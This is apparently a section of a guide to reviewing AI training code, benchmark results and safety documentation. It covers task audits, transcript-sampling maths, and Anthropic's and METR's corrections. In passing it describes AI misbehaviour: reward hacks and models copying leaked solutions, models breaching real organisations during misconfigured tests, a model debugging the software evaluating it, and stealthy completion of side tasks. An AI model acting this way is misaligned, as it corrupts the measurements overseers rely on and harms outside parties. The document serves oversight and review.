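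There are also practical objections: auditors who depend on a company for fees or access may hesitate to fail it, and teams may cram before the meeting. The researchers propose outside oversight of the auditors and a short notice period. Competitive pressure is harder to address, because a company that audits itself voluntarily can weaken the rules when a rival pulls ahead. The researchers consider binding rules for all competing developers the strongest remedy.

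They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if 10 percent of the work would fail. Two auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours in total over about three months, and the company would spend roughly 150 hours. They acknowledge that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits can't detect when they don't. The company could tell these apart by including a few people who had read only a summary of the work. If the auditors passed them as well, the test would be too easy.

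### Matching the review to the change

A team that can't examine all its training code closely should decide which changes need checks beyond reading the code. The table combines the review rates suggested earlier with the checks that would have exposed the errors described in this section. It is a starting point based on judgement, since no study has compared such procedures for training code.

| Change | Reading speed, lines an hour | Second reader | Small test run | Hold the large run until |
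|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, logs and other code that can't affect the model | Up to 400 | No | No | No hold |
| A faster or tidier version of existing training code | Up to 200 | If the first reader doesn't know the code | Old and new versions on the same data | The results match, or someone can explain the difference |
| A data filter or mask | 100–150 | Someone who knows the data | Yes, with an evaluation partway through | Someone has read examples of dropped data, or of text with its weights shown |
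| A reward function | 100–150 | Someone who tries to earn reward without doing the task | Yes, with a measure the reward doesn't use | Both readers have seen the results and some high-scoring attempts |
| Shared code that controls what reward functions can read | 100–150 | The person responsible for that rule in every environment | Yes, with forbidden inputs altered | Altering them no longer changes any reward |

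The team should classify a change by what it can affect, regardless of how it is described. Even a two-line cleanup belongs in the last row if it moves the chain of thought into a field that reward functions can read. Reading these changes slowly adds little time, because even a 50-line reward function takes only half an hour at 100 lines an hour.

The second reader should have a different job from the first. In the Lucent experiment, four reviewers with the same task found no more defects than two did. A second reader who spends half an hour trying to cheat the reward function is more likely to find the timeout trick than one who rechecks the same lines.

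A small run can be worthwhile even if it catches only some of the defects. Suppose it uses 1 percent of the large run's computing time and exposes half of the defects that would force a complete restart. On average, it then saves more computing time than it uses if more than 2 percent of large runs would otherwise have such a defect, because it prevents a restart in half of those cases. Counting the harm from defects that reach users would justify a small run at even lower defect rates.

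A hold needs a named person who can block the launch and a way to meet the deadline without skipping the check. If one set of tasks has an unchecked reward function on launch day, the team can leave those tasks out and start with the rest. The team should also save the model at regular intervals and record which version of the reward code scored each attempt. If someone finds a defect later, the team can then tell which part of the training it affected and restart from a version saved before that part.

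## Reviewing evaluation results

An evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks, scores its attempts and summarises the scores in a number. Developers use these numbers to decide whether a model is safe to release. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many organisations share so that they can compare models. Wrong scores are usually hard to spot, because 62 percent looks as plausible as 71 percent. Serious errors remained in two well-known benchmarks for about a year and a half, although experts had reviewed every task.

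### The order of checks

A reviewer should start with the tasks and work towards the conclusion, because an error at one step can make the later checks pointless. For example, if a third of the tasks are impossible to solve, a precise margin of error for the score isn't useful.

| Step | What to check | How haste can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task validity | Can a capable person solve the task from the instructions, and is the answer key right? | The reviewer reads the official solution and agrees with it, without trying the task |
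| 2. Configuration | Which model version, settings, tools, limits and network access did the run use? | The reviewer checks the plan and not the logs |
| 3. Scoring code | Does it accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one? | The reviewer tries only the official answer |
| 4. Transcripts (records of what the model did) | How did the model get its score? | The reviewer reads a handful, or only the failures |
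| 5. Statistics | Is the calculation right, and how uncertain is the result? | The reviewer accepts a smooth chart |
| 6. Claim | Does the number support the sentence people will quote? | Limits on the result drop out of the summary |

The last column is a judgement about what is likely to go wrong. The organisations that issued the corrections described below don't blame haste for their errors, and some of the errors got past reviewers who seem to have had plenty of time.

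### Tasks that passed review and were still wrong

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each of its 500 problems consists of a bug description and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. Three engineers independently checked each problem for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

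OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, a correct fix fails one set of tests unless it includes a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description didn't include. One description mentions a single bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

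The 59.4 percent is 82 of the 138 audited problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The share is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to solve. But nobody audited the rest, and tests that are too lenient would be more common among problems that models usually pass. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent, which would have left very little room to measure progress.

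OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken, which may be too low if the filter missed some.

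The best models had passed 80.3 percent of these tasks, or about 587. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, or about 512, then at least 75 of the passes came from broken tasks. A flawed benchmark can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had even more errors. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians originally checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity, and that second reviewers then examined a random sample.

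| Date | Epoch's account of the errors |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviewers found errors in about 5% of the sample |
| October 2025 | Epoch gave its original estimate as 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in 2% |
| May 2026 | An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems |
| June 2026 | Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of problems |

The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the June figure from its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

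If 42 percent of the problems had errors in 2024 as well, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of the flawed problems. The real share may have been higher, because Epoch has added problems since then and may have counted smaller errors in 2026. The gap is still large, probably because a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. A reviewer without that much time can only follow the author's solution, and may repeat the author's mistake.

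The best way to find faulty tasks in a new benchmark is to have a few people solve a random sample without seeing the answers. For an existing benchmark, a reviewer can use models' results to choose which tasks to check. A task that strong models always fail may be hard or broken, and 20 failed attempts that all give the same answer are a good reason to recheck the answer key.

### Settings and scoring

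A configuration error gives a correct score for a different test from the intended one. In 2025, Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times at its "high" reasoning setting, but a bug ran it at "medium". *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that, with the usual limits, the model scored 27 percent at "high" and 25 percent at "medium". Raising the limit on how much text the model could process had at least as much effect, as the score at "medium" was 29 percent with ten times the usual limit.

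Comparisons between models are especially sensitive to the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it through the task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, gives a score of 65.4 percent on a test of command-line work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5 percent in the same scaffold and 64.7 percent in OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 therefore leads by about eight points or by less than one, depending on the scaffold used for GPT-5.2-Codex, and a reviewer should ask which comparison the summary uses.

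The logs should show each run's settings, and the reviewer should compare them with the plan. Another easy check is to rerun an older model with a known score. If its score has moved by several points, the setup has probably changed.

Some settings have to be right before a cybersecurity evaluation starts, because checking the scores afterwards can't undo a breach. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Before the run, someone other than the person who set up the evaluation should try to connect to outside systems from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

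The reviewer can test the scoring code with answers whose correct score is obvious, including an empty answer, a wrong answer in the right format and a correct answer written in an unusual way. If the key is 0.5, for example, the code should normally accept "1/2" too. A reviewer in a hurry is likely to look for scoring errors only when the result is disappointing. This biases the final number upwards, because the team fixes the errors that lowered the score and misses those that raised it.

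### How many transcripts to read

A benchmark score doesn't show how a model reached its solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests for one problem require a setting that the description never mentions, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from its knowledge of later versions of the software. A person can distinguish such attempts from honest solutions by reading the transcripts, but not from the test results alone.

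To work out how many transcripts to read, suppose that a share *p* of them contain some fault and that the reviewer picks *n* at random. Each transcript has a probability of 1 − *p* of being free of the fault, so the probability that all *n* are free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the reviewer wants to meet the fault at least once with confidence *c*, this probability must be no more than 1 − *c*:

*(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − c*

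Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

*n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)*, rounded up

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs in 1 percent of transcripts, a reader needs to read *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) transcripts, which rounds up to 299. This assumes the reader always recognises the fault. A reader who notices it only half the time in effect sees it in 0.5 percent of transcripts and needs to read 598. The times below assume ten minutes per transcript.

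| Share of transcripts with the fault | Needed if the reader always notices | Reading time | Needed if the reader notices half | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours | 59 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours | 119 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours | 5,990 | 998 hours |

If the deadline is a week away, one person reading full-time for 40 hours could read 240 transcripts. For a fault that appears in 1 percent of transcripts, the chance of catching it at least once would be 91 percent for a reader who never misses it and 70 percent for one who notices it half the time. At a more realistic four hours a day, the same person would read 120 transcripts, and the chances would fall to 70 and 45 percent. Reading 598 transcripts in a week at that pace takes five people.

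Reading faster helps only if the reader still notices enough of the faults. Someone who spends five minutes on each transcript instead of ten gets through twice as many, but gains nothing if they notice half as large a share of the faults. Two readers normally do better with different transcripts. If each independently notices half the faults, reaching 95 percent confidence takes 796 readings when both read the same 398 transcripts, but 598 when they divide the work.

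The certainty a reviewer needs depends on the claim. A fault in 1 percent of transcripts can change an average score by at most one point, so a reviewer looking only for faults that affect at least 5 percent of transcripts could stop after 59 clean ones. But if the claim is that a model never tries to switch off its monitoring, a single attempt disproves it, and even 299 clean transcripts show only that the rate is probably below 1 percent.

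The formula also assumes that transcripts are independent. If a model attempts each task six times and one task has a leaked answer, all six attempts may contain the same fault. Reading one attempt from each of many tasks is then better than reading all six attempts at a few tasks. If the total number of transcripts is small, the reviewer can read fewer of them. For example, if 10 of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, reading about 260 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty transcript, provided the reviewer recognizes the fault.

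*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, combines automated and human reading. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model and uses AI models, keyword searches and people to flag possible reward hacks. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs. The whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software breaks and some tasks need repair. Keyword searches are good at finding more cases of a known fault, but a random sample is still useful for finding faults nobody has thought to search for.

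### A mistake in the statistics

METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates on about 230 tasks:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software should choose the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until 3 March 2026 the software also penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task, so their horizons were inflated. Correcting the mistake lowered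 the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

METR says when it corrected the mistake but not when the mistake entered the calculation. A reviewer could easily have missed it, because such penalties are a standard way to stop a curve from following random noise, and the fitted curves would have looked normal. The mistake also tended to lower the horizons of weak models, which made progress between weak and strong models look faster than it was.

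The 20 percent is small compared with METR's margin of error, which is often a factor of two in either direction. The mistake still matters because it pushed the results for the strongest models in the same direction each time, so testing more of them would not have averaged it out.

A reviewer can test a calculation like this with the kind of fixed rule that exposes the timeout defect in training code. The rule here is that a model's time horizon shouldn't fall if it does better on some tasks. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. METR used the corrected calculation, so the drop comes from a weakness of the chosen curve, not another programming mistake. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons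 of recent models by up to 35 percent.

The data behind the curve also need checking. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the strongest models.

### From the number to the claim

Even a correct number can lead to a false claim. For example, a model's time horizon measures human labour in hours, but METR (2026) warns in a note on the limits of its method that people often read it as how long the model can work by itself. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would. METR's tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

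Epoch's 2025 analysis of FrontierMath shows how an error in the first step can affect the conclusion. Models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that further attempts would raise this to no more than 70 percent. Of the remaining 30 percent, Epoch allowed 10 for problems with errors and concluded that the other 20 were probably too hard for the models of the time. It later found errors in 42 percent of all the problems. Faulty problems could therefore account for the entire 30 percent, although some of the errors may have been in problems that models solved anyway.

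The claim may also depend less on the evaluation than readers expect. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily have ruled this out if the model had scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but the model had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Even if one in ten relevant staff had thought it could, a random sample of 16 would have had a 19 percent chance of including none of them. Anthropic is open about relying on judgement, and a reviewer should make sure that any shorter summary includes this.

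### When a model debugs its own evaluation

According to section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 system card, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was evaluating the model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use such access to influence how its own abilities are measured.

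Anthropic judged that this was not a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It is more worried that in the future, as models improve and schedules stay short, teams "may accept code changes they don’t fully understand" or rely on a model for work that affects the evaluation. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing countermeasures.

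The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence about the model's goals presumably came from software the model had helped repair. An outside critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, objects that Anthropic acknowledges this circularity without resolving it. The objection is fair but doesn't apply to all the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested the model, and Anthropic looked at how it behaved when staff and some customers used it for ordinary work.

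Neither reason covers honest mistakes, which seem the more likely problem. Suppose the evaluation software crashes on 30 of 500 attempts, and a model fixes this by skipping them. If 300 attempts passed and the skipped ones would all have failed, the score rises from 60 percent (300 ÷ 500) to 64 percent (300 ÷ 470). An engineer with a release date approaching may be glad the crashes have stopped and approve the fix without asking what happened to the missing attempts.

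Anthropic doesn't say how many such changes there were or how closely people read them. A team in the same position can save the transcripts and score them with the code from before and after each fix. A person should then read every attempt that changed score or disappeared. In the example, that means reading 30 transcripts, which takes five hours at ten minutes each. The reader then doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the fix.

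Anthropic made a similar disclosure about a later model, though it concerns the time available for the assessment rather than who repaired the software. According to a summary on the website allthings.how, Anthropic gave a nearly final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview wrote in its review that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under time pressure, that some questions about Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed with the review.

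Using a second model as a reviewer doesn't make the check fully independent. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

Other organisations also describe using AI to check evaluations, though their accounts don't mention a model repairing its own test under a deadline. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI used agents based on its coding tool Codex and also had engineers judge the same tasks. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1 percent. Lenient tests raise scores, so a developer that had relied on the agents alone would have missed many of the errors that inflated its own results.

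### Fitting the review into a week

A developer can do much of this work before the new model is ready. The tasks, scoring code and statistical method don't depend on the new model, so reviewers can check them on older models' results without the pressure of a release date. They can check the configuration, transcripts and claim only after the final run.

Suppose two reviewers each have four hours a day for close reading over a five-day week, or 40 hours in total. They might spend two hours comparing the logs with the planned settings and four checking the calculations and the wording of the claim. That leaves 34 hours, enough to read 204 transcripts at ten minutes each. If they find no fault, they can be 95 percent confident that any fault they would always recognise affects less than about 1.5 percent of the transcripts. For a fault they would notice half the time, the limit is about 3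 percent.

They should publish that limit with the result. If the release decision depends on ruling out something rarer, the developer needs more readers or a later date, because reading the same 204 transcripts faster won't provide the missing evidence.

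## Reviewing safety documentation

Most people learn about a model's safety from documents that its developer writes, so an accurate evaluation does little to inform them if the document misreports it. Anthropic's published corrections show that its reviewers have missed wrong numbers and false statements. Outside reviewers exposed some of the more serious errors by asking for the evidence behind a sentence. Reading the text more slowly would probably not have revealed those errors.

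### The documents and their defects

Besides a system card for each model, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The risk report assesses the dangers from Anthropic's models and the measures against them. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, broken into claims that each need evidence. Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe, are structured the same way.

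These documents can be wrong in four main ways. The examples come from Anthropic's own corrections.

| Defect | Example | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Scores on a test with impossible coding tasks, in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Recalculate the scores from the saved results |
| Unsupported claim | Wording that suggested testers had attacked a whole monitoring system, when they had attacked one key component | Ask for the record of the test |
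| Omission | A risk report that left out the platforms where contractors rate and test models | Compare the report with a list of everywhere the models run |
| Statement that no longer matches practice | A description of a safeguard in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic changed within two days | Ask the person who runs the safeguard on the day of publication |

Every check in the last column uses something outside the document. A reviewer who has only the text can notice contradictions and weak arguments, but not most wrong scores.

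### Evidence on reading documents

The best-known advice on checking specifications comes from *Software Inspection* (1993), in which Gilb and Graham recommended a rate of about one 300-word page an hour. Most people can read 300 words in under two minutes, so reviewers spend nearly all of the hour comparing the page with its sources and with rules for what a good specification contains. The figure comes from experience with industrial inspections, not from an experiment that assigned reading speeds at random, so, as with code, finding many defects may have slowed the inspectors down.

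Reviewing one page an hour makes sense for a specification because programmers may write hundreds of lines of code from one page. A system card also contains charts, sample conversations and background, and many of its pages have little effect on any decision. That rate is therefore reasonable only for the pages that support the main conclusions.

A team can also use slow reading to decide whether a draft is ready for full review. Modern Analyst's *Using Extreme Inspections to Significantly Improve Requirements Practice* recommends inspecting a specification to judge its quality, without trying to find and correct every defect. For a 200-page card, a reviewer could spend ten hours checking ten random pages. If the reviewer finds six errors, the whole card probably has about 120, plus any the reviewer missed. Sending the card back to its authors is then better than asking colleagues to find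 the errors one by one.

Medical journals have measured yield directly by planting errors in manuscripts. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent 420 reviewers for the British Medical Journal a paper with eight planted weaknesses. Those who returned a review commented on an average of two, a yield of 25 percent. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

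Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, studied 607 reviewers for one journal, using three manuscripts that each contained nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first manuscript, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Those who attended a training course or studied a self-teaching package after the first manuscript found about one more major error in the second than untrained reviewers did, but the benefit had disappeared six months after training.

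These yields are a reason not to rely on one expert's reading, but they may not apply to system cards. The medical reviewers were outsiders without access to the underlying data, and many of the planted errors were flaws in study design that an expert could recognise from the text. A developer's own staff can look up the data. If they don't, they could do worse than the medical reviewers on wrong numbers, which often can't be detected from the text alone. The experiments also didn't assign reading times, so they can't show how many pages an hour a reviewer should read.

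### Hours for a 200-page card

The table again assumes four hours of close reading a day for each person, or 20 a week.

| Reading rate | Total hours | Working days for one reader | Readers needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page an hour | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 pages an hour | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 pages an hour | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

At 20 pages an hour, a reader has three minutes per page, which is enough to follow the argument but not to look up the sources. The documents are getting longer. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has at least 124 pages. Its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has at least 316. At five pages an hour, the reading time rises from about 25 hours for the earlier card to about 63 for the later one.

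A team can save time by reading only the decisive pages at the slowest rate. It should divide those pages among reviewers by claim, because the evidence for one claim may be spread over several chapters. For example, in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic called the alignment risk "low" in the summary on page 3 but "very low" in the full assessment, which starts on page 52. If each reviewer had read 40 consecutive pages, no one would have seen both statements. Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after the card's date.

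An invented 200-page card could be divided like this:

| Reviewer | Claim | Pages at 1 an hour | Pages at 5 an hour | Pages at 20 an hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | The model can't do a researcher's job | 10 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Ben | The model has no dangerous hidden goals | 10 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Carla | The safeguards block help with weapons | 10 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| David | The summary matches the chapters | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

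The reading takes 49 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to read everything at one page an hour. In a 20-hour week, Anna, Ben and Carla each have five or six hours left to question the authors. David has 15 hours to compare the summary with the other three reviewers' findings and trace numbers from the remaining pages.

### Errors that Anthropic corrected after publication

Anthropic lists later changes at the front of its system cards, so outsiders can see some of the errors its reviewers missed. On 2 September 2025, it corrected the scores for impossible coding tasks in the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card, more than three months after publication. Someone had found the error by 5 August, when Anthropic published the right scores in a supplement about Opus 4.1, but the original card remained uncorrected for another four weeks.

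A correction to the Opus 4.5 card shows how a false statement about training can change what a score means. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but it had reshuffled the public training and test puzzles and trained on a mixture of both. The original chart showed scores on the public test puzzles, some of which the model may have seen in training. Anthropic replaced these with scores on puzzles it had not used for training. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed this problem, because finding it required knowing what was in the training data.

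A day after the date on the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. It also updated its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. Another correction concerned the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which had described a change to one benchmark's grading that wasn't yet in place for the published runs.

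A much larger error involved Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the usual records could not show that the filters were off.

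Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms and rated the chemical and biological risk "very low". In August, the company raised its rating for that period to "low". Claude Sonnet 5 searched the exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web doesn't mention a human check of unflagged transcripts, which would have helped show how much Sonnet 5 missed.

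Reading the February report more slowly would probably not have revealed the gap, because nothing in it indicated that the filters were off on these platforms. To find it, a reviewer would have needed a list of every place where people could use the models and proof that the filters worked in each one. Anthropic concluded that other similar problems are more likely to exist than it had thought.

### Why corrections can make a developer look worse

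The number of published corrections depends on how many errors a developer makes, how many it finds and how many it discloses. Suppose one developer makes 20 errors in a card, finds 10 and publishes corrections for all 10. Another makes 40, finds 8 and publishes corrections for 2. The first looks more careless because it published five times as many corrections, but it made half as many errors.

Anthropic's changelogs therefore can't show whether its documents are less accurate than those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When OpenAI reversed its position on SWE-Bench Pro, it was changing its advice about a benchmark, not correcting a system card. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards. The rivals may have had no such failures, or they may not have found or disclosed them.

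Some readers give credit for disclosure. Thezvi thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August 2026 report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His judgement depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst ones. An outsider can detect unannounced edits by saving each document at release and comparing it with later versions, but this won't reveal uncorrected errors.

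### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage and one section of the February 2026 risk report. It worked from unredacted drafts or unpublished supporting material and could question Anthropic's staff.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
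| Review finished | 28 October 2025 | 4 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Time taken | About 10 weeks | 3 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues | METR expected changes that would resolve 1 significant and 1 minor issue |

METR calls an issue significant if it creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. The counts show that Anthropic responded to criticism, but they don't measure yield. The pilot's figures are also net changes, since METR added some new issues.

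For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not directly penalised the model for revealing misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. This was months before Anthropic disclosed the chain-of-thought training error in later models.

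METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with accounts from employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. One interview is weak evidence, particularly since the employee may not have known about every part of training.

It took longer to check Anthropic's claim that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that five had first given more positive answers. Three had said a replacement was likely within three months with better tools, and two had said it was already possible. METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them, and worried that they might have felt pressured.

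METR's own account was also wrong. When METR later reviewed the section on automated research, Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. These showed that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question again. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR had already read the claim closely and criticised it in March, but the error emerged only after METR received this material.

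The survey was weak even with the right count. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), its lowest answer option was a probability below 50 percent, so 16 people who each saw a 40 percent chance would have given the same answer as 16 who saw no chance. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage.

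Another score was probably wrong in the opposite direction. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but suspected slightly more strongly that the other experiments had undetected problems. A reviewer who finds one error should check other results from the same software or team.

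METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR based its own conclusion partly on its evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model largely automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use was not available when the model was released, so a correct conclusion does not prove that the original document justified it.

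METR's independence also had limits, because it had signed a confidentiality agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR reports that Anthropic required only one minor rewording across the two, and says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

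Anthropic asked its own model Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report, with access to internal documents, messages and code. The review took 24 minutes. A person reading 20 pages an hour would cover eight pages in that time. Its criticisms were that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway. People still needed time to act on the results of a fast AI check, as they did with the evaluation software that Anthropic debugged under time pressure.

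### A procedure for reviewing a card

The procedure below is a judgement based on these errors, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a card contains 600 numbers, and 40 of them support the decision to release the model.

1. List the main claims and rank them by what depends on them. If the developer would delay the release should a claim prove false, that claim goes first. A claim that several others rely on also ranks high.
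2. Trace all 40 decisive numbers to the saved results, and recalculate each one. The reviewer should record the model version, the settings and the file used. At five minutes each, this takes three hours and 20 minutes.
3. Check a random sample of the other 560. Sixty take another five hours. If all 60 are right, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of the rest are wrong, which could still be 28 numbers.
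4. Look for omissions with lists that the card's authors didn't write, such as a list of every product and platform that uses the model, or the incident log. For each item, ask where the card covers it and what evidence shows that the safeguards work there.
5. On the day of publication, ask the people responsible for each safeguard whether its description is still correct.
6. Record what nobody checked, including missing survey answers, failed runs and sources the reviewer couldn't open. Publish the record with the card, so that readers don't mistake an unchecked claim for a verified one.
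7. After correcting an error, search every other document that uses the same number or statement.

The developer can test the procedure by planting false numbers in a copy of the draft. METR has recommended similar tests of Anthropic's review processes, including its review of code changes. The test should include false claims that are consistent with the rest of the document, since a reader can catch those only by checking the source.

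If the deadline arrives before the reviewers have checked a decisive claim, the developer should postpone the decision that depends on it. The developer can remove less important claims or label them as unchecked. Deleting a decisive claim from the card would only hide that it was unchecked, because the developer would still rely on it to release the model.
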